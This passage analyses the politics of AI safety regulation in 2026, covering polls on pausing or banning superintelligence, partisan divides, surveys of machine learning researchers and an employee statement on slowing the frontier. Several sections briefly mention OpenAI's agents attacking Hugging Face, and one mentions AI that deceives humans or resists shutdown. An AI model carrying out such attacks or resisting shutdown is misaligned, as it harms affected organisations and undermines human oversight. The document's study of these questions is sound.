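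### What voters in each party think

Voters seem less divided than their representatives, but Democrats gave AI more weight in November 2026. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. This gap in how much AI mattered to voters doesn't show that Republicans want weaker rules. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills. Supporters of the party out of power may also be more likely to say that any grievance drove their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

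Support for regulating AI is broad enough to imply some agreement across the parties. Hindustan Times reports that about eight in ten Americans support regulation even if it slows innovation. If Democrats made up half the public and all of them agreed, 60% of everyone else would still have to agree to reach that total. Many of those people are independents, so this calculation can't give a figure for Republicans, but it leaves little room for a party-line split. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 is weaker evidence of agreement across the parties. In that poll, 64% said that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Under the same assumption, only 28% of non-Democrats would have to agree.

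It is harder to say whether the gap between the parties has grown. The 2023 poll on a six-month pause and the 2025 poll on superintelligence used different questions, and their totals aren't broken down by party. The exit poll was taken only once, after three years of pause campaigns and two months after Sanders announced his bill, so it can't show whether the 26-point gap opened in 2023, in 2025 or in the autumn of 2026.

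Republican support for the Green New Deal fell within months of the plan becoming famous, which shows what a widening partisan gap on AI safety would look like. A pollster could test for the same effect by asking one group of voters about independent audits alone and another about audits proposed by a party whose senators also want to ban superintelligence, then comparing Republicans' answers. Repeating the first question each year would show whether Republicans and Democrats were drifting apart for other reasons.

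### Why the parties' officials differ

Industry money does not explain the partisan division well because it goes to both parties. Leading the Future helped elect candidates from both. Ron Conway, who gave to that group, also funds Project Blueprint, which tries to repair relations between Democrats and the technology industry. Barack Obama and Kamala Harris have endorsed the project. No leading AI company has fully backed any of the big federal proposals. Such money could weaken bills in both parties, and the industry may have had more effect on Republicans through the White House, where Sacks and company leaders got the 90-day review of new models watered down.

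Electoral interest explains more, at least for the autumn of 2026. Johnson mentioned how many days remained until the election when he dismissed the alarm, and Thune said that Democrats were holding up a revised version of a bill the Commerce Committee had passed in 2024. Democrats also had reasons to emphasise the contrast. RedState reported that Obama had told a private meeting he would make AI the "centerpiece" of his agenda if he were running again, and the Los Angeles Times reported that possible presidential candidates were hurrying out AI plans. After the election, Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, though Ansari had just renewed her call for a ban. If calls for a ban had been the main obstacle to the talks, hers should have made him less hopeful.

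Congress had also failed to pass bipartisan AI bills before any member proposed a ban. In 2023 Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings for senators and technology executives. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away, while Hickok and Rotenberg, who campaign for open hearings, also blame the secrecy of the meetings.

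Trump's opposition seems to be the strongest cause of the partisan divide over AI safety, and the best evidence comes from Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a committee in Utah's House without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate. It asked for roughly what audit advocates want, and Sanders didn't announce his ban until almost seven months later. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a single local race, but his voters evidently didn't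 punish him for the bill.

Some Republicans have opposed Trump on AI. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and all but one senator voted in 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze from Trump's budget bill. But Republicans who defy him on preemption are protecting their own states' powers, which is easier than voting for new federal duties that he calls unnecessary. Democrats may still be able to get the four Republican votes they need in the Senate. Hashim expects heavy losses to embolden Republicans to cross Trump, and predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass early in 2027.

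Calls for a ban have so far done little visible damage to the bipartisan bills, but only three months have passed, and the ban is becoming more closely associated with Democrats. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Khanna is preparing a bill that would prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards are in place. If the party's presidential candidates adopt such demands, as Carson predicts, Republican senators weighing a vote for Trahan's audits will have to explain to their primary voters how her bill differs from the ban.

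## Public support and official resistance

Republican voters may be easier to persuade than their senators expect. In June 2026, 77% of the Republicans in one survey chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI over no regulation. Americans in general tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down, and many say they would pause it. The British government has still refused to back a ban on superintelligence, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary promises to binding safety rules. Ban campaigners cite the polls as proof that officials are out of step with the public. The polls support that claim for regulation in general, but support for a ban varies greatly with the alternatives the pollster offers.

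### Polls on a pause or a ban

The earliest polls date from 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's letter. The polling company YouGov asked Americans about a pause in several ways, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then tried a more neutral wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025) ran its own poll the month it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 10 and 11 June 2026.

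Three more polls followed after Sanders announced his bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that Data for Progress, a progressive firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers Politico's results, and the Egyptian news outlet El Balad covers Quinnipiac University's in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

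| Pollster and date | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | A pause on AI research, for or against | 58–61% for, depending on the wording |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | A pause, in more neutral wording | 51% for, 25% against |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause | Just under two-thirds for |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
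| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or compulsory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The Sanders and Casar bill, for or against | 68% for, 25% against |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause work on more advanced models, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, about 1 October 2026 | Pause, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

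The AI Policy Institute described the ban in almost identical words both times it asked about it. According to the questions printed in its *AI Toplines* (2026), building AI more powerful than today's would be "illegal for the time being", until research had proved such systems safe. At least two-thirds of the voters who preferred this ban to no regulation didn't choose it when they could have standards instead. The institute takes this to mean that they were rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for a prohibition. Quinnipiac's results fit that reading. When people could choose a pause or a slowdown, 77% chose one or the other, but only 30% chose the pause.

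Advocates of audits can cite the survey to tell legislators that most people who say they support a ban would settle for audits. Ban campaigners can cite the same survey, because it suggests that if opponents block all other rules, voters would choose a ban over no rules by more than three to one.

The institute's ban was also broader than a ban on superintelligence, since it covered every system more powerful than those on the market. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with a statement presented without a counterargument, while the 21% may be too low. A few days before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026)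 reported a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all.

The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill needs similar care. People asked whether they support a bill compare it with current law, which does little to restrain frontier AI. Common Dreams reported the result a week after Sanders announced the bill, before most voters could have heard the case against it. The Green New Deal had 81% support at the same early stage.

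Few Americans seem to object to AI on principle. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. These questions were about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of views on superintelligence, but a campaign that condemned the technology itself would start with less support than one that asked for proof of safety.

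### China, medicine and jobs

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Their reasons for not stopping it included competition with China and hope for medical advances.

Voters give less weight to competition with China when asked to choose between careful and fast AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, but 81% put safety ahead of leading the race. None of these questions described a halt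 in which American companies would stop while Chinese ones carried on.

Concern about jobs adds to public support for caution on AI. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Around half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

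The AI Policy Institute presented arguments for and against several policies before asking respondents for their views. They supported federal testing for national security risks by 59% to 23%, and mandatory safety tests before release by 71% to 13%. Of the safety measures compared by party, shared safety standards with other countries had the least support. After reading that China might continue without restrictions, respondents supported these standards by 55% to 26%, with 49% support among Republicans. An audit law could work without an international agreement, but a ban that left out China would invite the objection that China might continue without restrictions.

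### How much voters care

Legislators also want to know how many people would change their vote over an issue, which pollsters call its salience. Three-quarters of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, though they were predicting other people's priorities as much as stating their own. In the ranking that Holly Elmore cited, AI danger already came above abortion and guns.

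AI seems to have ranked below distrust of politics and the cost of living in 2026, but above some issues that have decided elections for decades. After the *Cook Political Report*, which analyses elections, polled 37 swing districts in September, its editor, Amy Walter, concluded that voters saw the election as a rejection of the whole political system. Yasmin Radjy of Swing Left, a group that helps elect Democrats, said her organisation heard "system is broken" more than any other theme, including the cost of living, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. The ranking is rough because Radjy was describing conversations and Elmore was describing a poll.

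People's statements about how they will vote are also a poor guide. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from super PACs backed by AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Most candidates that Leading the Future supported won anyway, but many held safe seats, so they may have lost votes over the money and still won.

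Data centres are the one AI issue on which many Americans have voted directly. According to Landes, communities held roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and voters passed about 33 that restricted them. Their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and the strain on local infrastructure. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, reported in Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that only 14% named a dislike of AI itself as their top concern.

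Opposition to data centers rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*. Campaigners would be wrong to count all of this as support for banning superintelligence, since someone who votes against a noisy data center nearby might be content to see it built in the next county.

One result suggests that AI itself still matters to some of these voters. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules. Only 38% would do so if the AI systems inside had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements and the deal included help for displaced workers. These conditions would not reduce a neighbour's electricity bill or the noise, yet support for a ban fell by a third. People may have been partly objecting to the AI, or many of them may accept any reasonable-sounding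 compromise.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

The critics in *The American Prospect* feared that talk of extinction would distract from fraud, monopoly and other harms that AI companies already cause. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. They measured how much people worried about each kind of risk.

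Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, they were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The three-state poll fits this finding. About three in five voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, and about three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people who lose work to AI.

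The experiments answer the critics on public concern, but they measured worry soon after people read a few headlines. People can also worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can find time for hearings on both.

### The British refusal

Alex Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to back it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

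The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included 15 former ministers; Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service; and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. People with those careers would be very unlikely to sign something that made them look like cranks, but most of them have less to lose than a serving minister.

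The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills that start this way rarely become law without government support. More than 70 members of the two houses signed the call for a ban. That is only about one in twenty, but it is not far short of the 93 Westminster politicians who had signed ControlAI's much milder statement by May. If asking for a ban had repelled most sympathetic lawmakers, far fewer should have signed.

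### The White House and voluntary promises

Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His administration has relied on agreements that companies can leave. In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" to build their own energy supply so that households wouldn't pay for it. In September, Trump and technology executives reached a safety agreement that provides for independent evaluations and regular meetings but adds no binding federal rules.

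Quinnipiac polled Americans just after that agreement, and 86% said AI companies should have to comply with independent safety standards even if doing so slowed development. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults in June and July found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Among Republicans, 58% said too little, up from 53% in the winter.

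Some of the most impressive figures are weaker evidence. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Sanders cited a 97% figure to argue that Congress was ignoring voters. That figure is the share of respondents in a Gallup survey who agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but they were divided over who should write them. About 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, so the White House could quote the same survey in defence of voluntary agreements. Independent testing had more support, at 72%.

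### Explaining the gap

The Trump administration resists both a ban and compulsory standards, which 86% of the public supports. Far fewer people would choose a ban if they could have standards instead. Explaining only why officials resist a ban therefore leaves out much of the gap between officials and voters.

Officials may think the public's opinions are too shallow to act on. Answers vary widely from question to question, and pollsters disagree even on simpler matters, which supports that view. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, while the Associated Press and NORC put the share at 64%. In the NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than those over 60, but in the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern was lowest among people under 35. Many people are also still catching up with the subject.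 In March, a slight majority told pollsters that AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge of AI and found that just under half could correctly judge whether AI can deceive humans. High scorers were more likely to call the risks a good reason not to develop advanced AI, which suggests that better information wouldn't weaken support for restrictions. But the test included questions about deception and about AI that resists being shut down, so people who already thought AI was dangerous had an advantage.

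Opinion about the general direction of policy has been steadier. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 82% of Americans wanted to go slowly and deliberately, and a Fox News poll more than two years later found about the same share in favour of care. When June 2026 polling paired an oversight option with a lighter one, the lighter option never got more than 24%. These polls give officials no reason to doubt that voters want rules, though officials can reasonably doubt that voters want a ban.

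Lobbying is a better explanation of why audits have stalled. Industry objections had already helped to weaken the White House's planned review of new models. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) provides evidence of a subtler effect. In its survey, senior congressional staff regularly misjudged what their constituents wanted, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. The survey came before AI was a campaign issue, but an advocate who gets thirty minutes with a staffer may well be talking to someone who doesn't know how popular audits are.

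Money can't fully explain official resistance, because Anthropic gave to candidates who wanted regulation, and Trump's remarks about conspiracies suggest he has convictions of his own. Britain has no super PACs, but ministers there met AI companies and their allies hundreds of times while ControlAI was recruiting backbenchers.

The public partly shares American officials' fear of foreign rivals. But that fear better explains refusing a one-sided pause than resisting independent testing, and most voters who think competing with China is important still put safety first. Burnham's government isn't defending a national lead over China in frontier models, so its refusal probably has more to do with investment, relations with Washington or doubts about whether a ban would work. Testing this explanation would require access to the government's private advice.

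Officials may also understand enforcement better than the public does. The AI Policy Institute's question about a ban did not mention inspectors, prison terms, or how a court would decide that a system was too powerful. Landes lists the problems that the Sanders and Casar bill would face, including the need for a definition of superintelligence that survives a constitutional challenge, a 20-year penalty that some Democrats may reject, and the lack of a matching international agreement. Voters who chose the ban in a web survey had no reason to think about these problems, and support might fall if pollsters described them.

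However, there is little sign that officials as a group know the subject well. In 2022 and 2023 Sophia Hatz and her colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States, and many said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most of the officials still favoured government oversight. Local officials don't regulate frontier models, and those who do may know more. Enforcement is a much weaker objection to audits, since governments already review drugs before they go on sale. When the AI Policy Institute compared a safety review for AI with the one for new drugs, voters preferred the AI review to a lighter approach by 68% to 20%.

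## How calls for a ban affect safety researchers' standing in machine learning

The safety reviews that voters prefer would need people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them will come from machine learning. AI safety researchers depend on that field throughout their careers. Universities and AI companies hire them, colleagues write papers with them, and reviewers decide which of those papers appear at the main conferences. The companies also choose which outsiders may test a model before its release. Some safety researchers worry that people in machine learning will hear a demand to prohibit superintelligence, assume that everyone in AI safety supports it, and stop cooperating with anyone they see as an enemy of the field.

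Some proposals give machine learning researchers good reason to feel threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would stop many academics from publishing their work on more efficient AI and put larger university computing clusters under international monitoring. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would affect few academics, if any. A safety researcher could also lose standing with colleagues who know she doesn't want to close their laboratories, because they might conclude from her association with the campaigners that she is a poor judge of evidence.

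### LeCun and Ng against Hinton and Bengio

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist when the 2023 letter called for a pause. He said he disagreed with its premise, and compared it to the Catholic Church asking for a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, called the pause a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt technologies they don't understand would set a bad precedent.

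That October, Ng accused large companies of encouraging fear of extinction to win rules that would burden open-source competitors. Hinton replied that this theory didn't fit his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to close off AI research and ban open models.

LeCun's answer is close to what safety researchers fear, because he treated a warning about danger as support for closing the field. Bengio had signed the pause letter but Hinton had not, so it seems that a researcher can attract this accusation just by saying that AI might cause extinction. Ng was already sceptical before the letter, and in 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun and Ng both later opposed SB 1047, although it would have let frontier development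 continue.

Prominent researchers still disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts LeCun's estimate of the chance at a "confident 0%" and Hinton's at about 50%, though LeCun's own figure in a 2023 post was below 1%. The paper took estimates from a list on PauseAI's website, so at least some academics are willing to use a ban campaign's data. LeCun, who doesn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, has since left Meta to develop a different kind of AI. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in September 2026 he told the Security Council that the AI race "is not a law of nature", according to Scripps News. He evidently kept his standing with governments after signing two public calls to stop some AI development, but he was already among the most famous researchers in the field, and a doctoral student who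 signed them would have no such reputation to rely on.

### What surveys of researchers show

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest results, which come from answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team emailed 19,874 people who had published at six venues in 2023 and that about 10% replied. People at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

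The survey asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. In October 2023 the median had been 5% and the average 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. The average rose by only two points. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the newer survey, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found between 38% and 51%, depending on the version.

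*Views on AI Existential Risk* also shows how unrepresentative an interested audience can be. People at a public event at Harvard University gave a median estimate between 40% and 60% before the event began. The question was slightly different, but the gap is so large that a safety researcher who mostly meets people like these could badly misjudge her machine learning colleagues' views.

Support for safety research has not fallen since the campaigns began. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. In December 2024 the figure was 72%. These surveys had different samples, and the 2021 paper described safety broadly enough to include making systems more reliable, which few engineers would oppose. Still, the share should have dropped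 after 2023 if the pause letter had turned researchers against safety work in general.

Researchers also seem to distinguish supporting safety research from wanting to slow AI down. Only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents thought slower progress over the next five years would be best. If the same people answered this question and the one about safety research, at least 38% of them wanted more safety research without preferring a slower pace.

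*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests a similar distinction. Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academics. Of these, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the sample thought the risks were overstated but still wanted technical researchers to be concerned about them.

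Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity. For example, 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and worried people may read more about safety. Field also gave each participant one of four passages, including a dramatic account of the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

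In another survey, a team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 5% named hype. These results don't contradict AI Impacts, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud. But a safety researcher who opens a conversation with extinction is raising a concern few of her colleagues would mention first.

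None of these surveys asked whether governments should prohibit superintelligence. Several asked about the pace of AI development, including a survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) described. Another was run by the technology site Cybernews in October 2026 and covered in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The table lists the question from each survey that comes closest to asking about a ban.

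| Survey | Nearest question to a ban | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Which pace over the next five years would make you most optimistic? | 34% faster, 29% the current pace, 34% slower |
| Field, 2025 | When should we build artificial general intelligence? One option was "never" | No consensus; most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" |
| Tech Brew, April 2025 | Should AI develop as quickly as possible? | About 40% no, 29% yes |
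| Cybernews, in Playtech, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier development? | 39% slow it, 16% halt it temporarily, 26% keep it |

The Cybernews survey is the only one conducted after the attack on Hugging Face, and just over half of its respondents wanted a slowdown or a temporary halt. It had only 103 participants, so even with a random sample each figure would be uncertain by up to ten points. About 38% considered human misuse of AI the biggest danger of the next decade, while 20% chose misaligned systems. Some who wanted a slowdown may therefore have been thinking of cyberattacks or disinformation.

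### Looking for the cost

If calling for a ban damages safety researchers' standing, the damage should appear first where people know who the researcher is. The main machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which protects a researcher who has signed a petition unless a reviewer has already seen her paper online. Employers, possible co-authors and the companies that grant access to their models know who she is.

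No published study seems to compare how safety researchers who call for a ban and those who don't fare in any of these areas. One could send heads of research groups applications that are identical except that some mention the applicant's signature on the *Statement on Superintelligence*. One could also compare outside testers' contracts with AI companies before and after a tester endorsed a ban, although the companies rarely publish such contracts.

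The available evidence on outside researchers' access to AI companies is mildly reassuring. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate what its agents had done, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. By then, campaigners had been demanding a halt for more than three years. But METR doesn't campaign for a prohibition, so we can't infer from the invitation how OpenAI would treat a tester that did.

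Palisade Research, a safety non-profit that broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon's warning about the AI companies, provides a closer test. SMARTmania reports that Palisade filmed 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talking about the dangers of AI, and had released 12 of the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. The series still shows that some company researchers will appear on camera for an organisation with alarming views.

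Other accounts suggest that people hold back in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hinton waited until he had left Google before criticising the industry in public. However, these accounts describe people softening warnings about danger, which they could have done even if nobody had called for a ban. They may fear sounding foolish to journalists, employers or investors as much as to other scientists.

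### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* later reported more than 1,250 signatories. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, was one of them.

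The researchers' statement said that industry and government "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories wanted Washington to help build those tools in case they became necessary. This was more cautious than the account from ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, which wrote that they had "begged" the US government to slow AI down. MIRI had asked for much the same tools, which it called an "off-switch". Employees of the companies MIRI wants to stop have therefore endorsed one of its intermediate requests, though not the ban that MIRI hopes will follow.

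Some signatories went further than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

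Open support for the Sanders and Casar bill seems much rarer among people still working at the frontier companies. The Los Angeles Times quoted endorsements from two of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. Some colleagues may agree with them in private, but the bill is also very different from the statement. The statement calls for the government to prepare for a slowdown that may never come, while the bill would impose a pause at once and permanently forbid what the companies are trying to build.

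The employees closest to frontier AI have become much more willing to discuss slowing down, even while others were loudly demanding a ban. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the worry, that such demands make the whole subject disreputable among scientists. The ban campaign may still have had a milder effect. Without it, more academics might have supported the employees, or the employees might have asked for more.

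### Whether campaigners or models changed researchers' minds

In AI Impacts' surveys, the estimated year by which machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, and then to 2042. The biggest jump followed the release of ChatGPT. The pause letter also came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but a much better chatbot gives engineers a far stronger reason to expect faster progress than a letter does.

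The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, so it didn't change in the year of the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, when campaigners had the most attention. It reached 10% by December 2024, well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither the peak of advocacy nor the most alarming incidents can therefore explain the increase. It may have come from steadily improving models, or from arguments that took a year or two to spread.

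The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" mostly cited advances in AI as their reason. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI said that in four years AI had gone from understanding language to "superhuman feats of software engineering". Zhao said it was progressing at a rate that society might not be ready for. Separately, Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years.

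The statement came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, and gathering signatures across rival companies probably takes longer. Researchers had also been discussing collective action before the attack. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, asked whether company researchers might accept some personal risk and pledge to stop work under agreed conditions. The attack may have persuaded many people to sign a text that others were already preparing. Gao's talk of an intelligence explosion also comes from decades of writing about AI risk. Safety researchers therefore seem to have supplied some of the ideas, even if the models made their colleagues take those ideas seriously.

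### What signing costs an employee

Max Tegmark said in 2025 that someone at a leading company would have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* but feared the effect on his career. Tegmark suggested that such people promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement replied that he didn't expect anyone there to suffer for signing it. As far as he knew, colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047 had faced no pushback. Neither report is strong evidence, because Tegmark was recruiting signatories and the employee could report only the consequences he had heard of.

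Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was presumably safer, because an employee could join more than a thousand others, including her own superiors, in a request that committed her company to nothing. People have also made blunter statements under their own names. Evan Hubinger wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" while still working at Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying". But both comments fit what their companies' leaders were saying that month. Alex Turner, who said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, had left Google DeepMind in June.

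Scholz and Cerón Uribe took a greater risk, since the bill they endorsed could put their employers out of business. If either company had fired them for it, the news would probably have spread quickly. It would be much harder to tell whether a manager had passed them over for promotion or kept them off a sensitive project, and such effects could take years to show. Their risk also differs from an academic's, because engineers with frontier experience are scarce and can usually find another job, while a doctoral student who endorses a ban may need a reference from a professor whose research it would stop.

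## What happens to credibility when a proposed limit is passed without disaster

Someone who signs a call for a limit on AI stakes some of her reputation on where that limit is. If companies build past it and nothing terrible happens, an official may remember her signature the next time she warns him. Even some people in the AI safety community say the 2023 pause letter now looks like a false alarm. They say the same of OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI released the full model about nine months later, and no disaster followed.

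### Limits that companies had already passed

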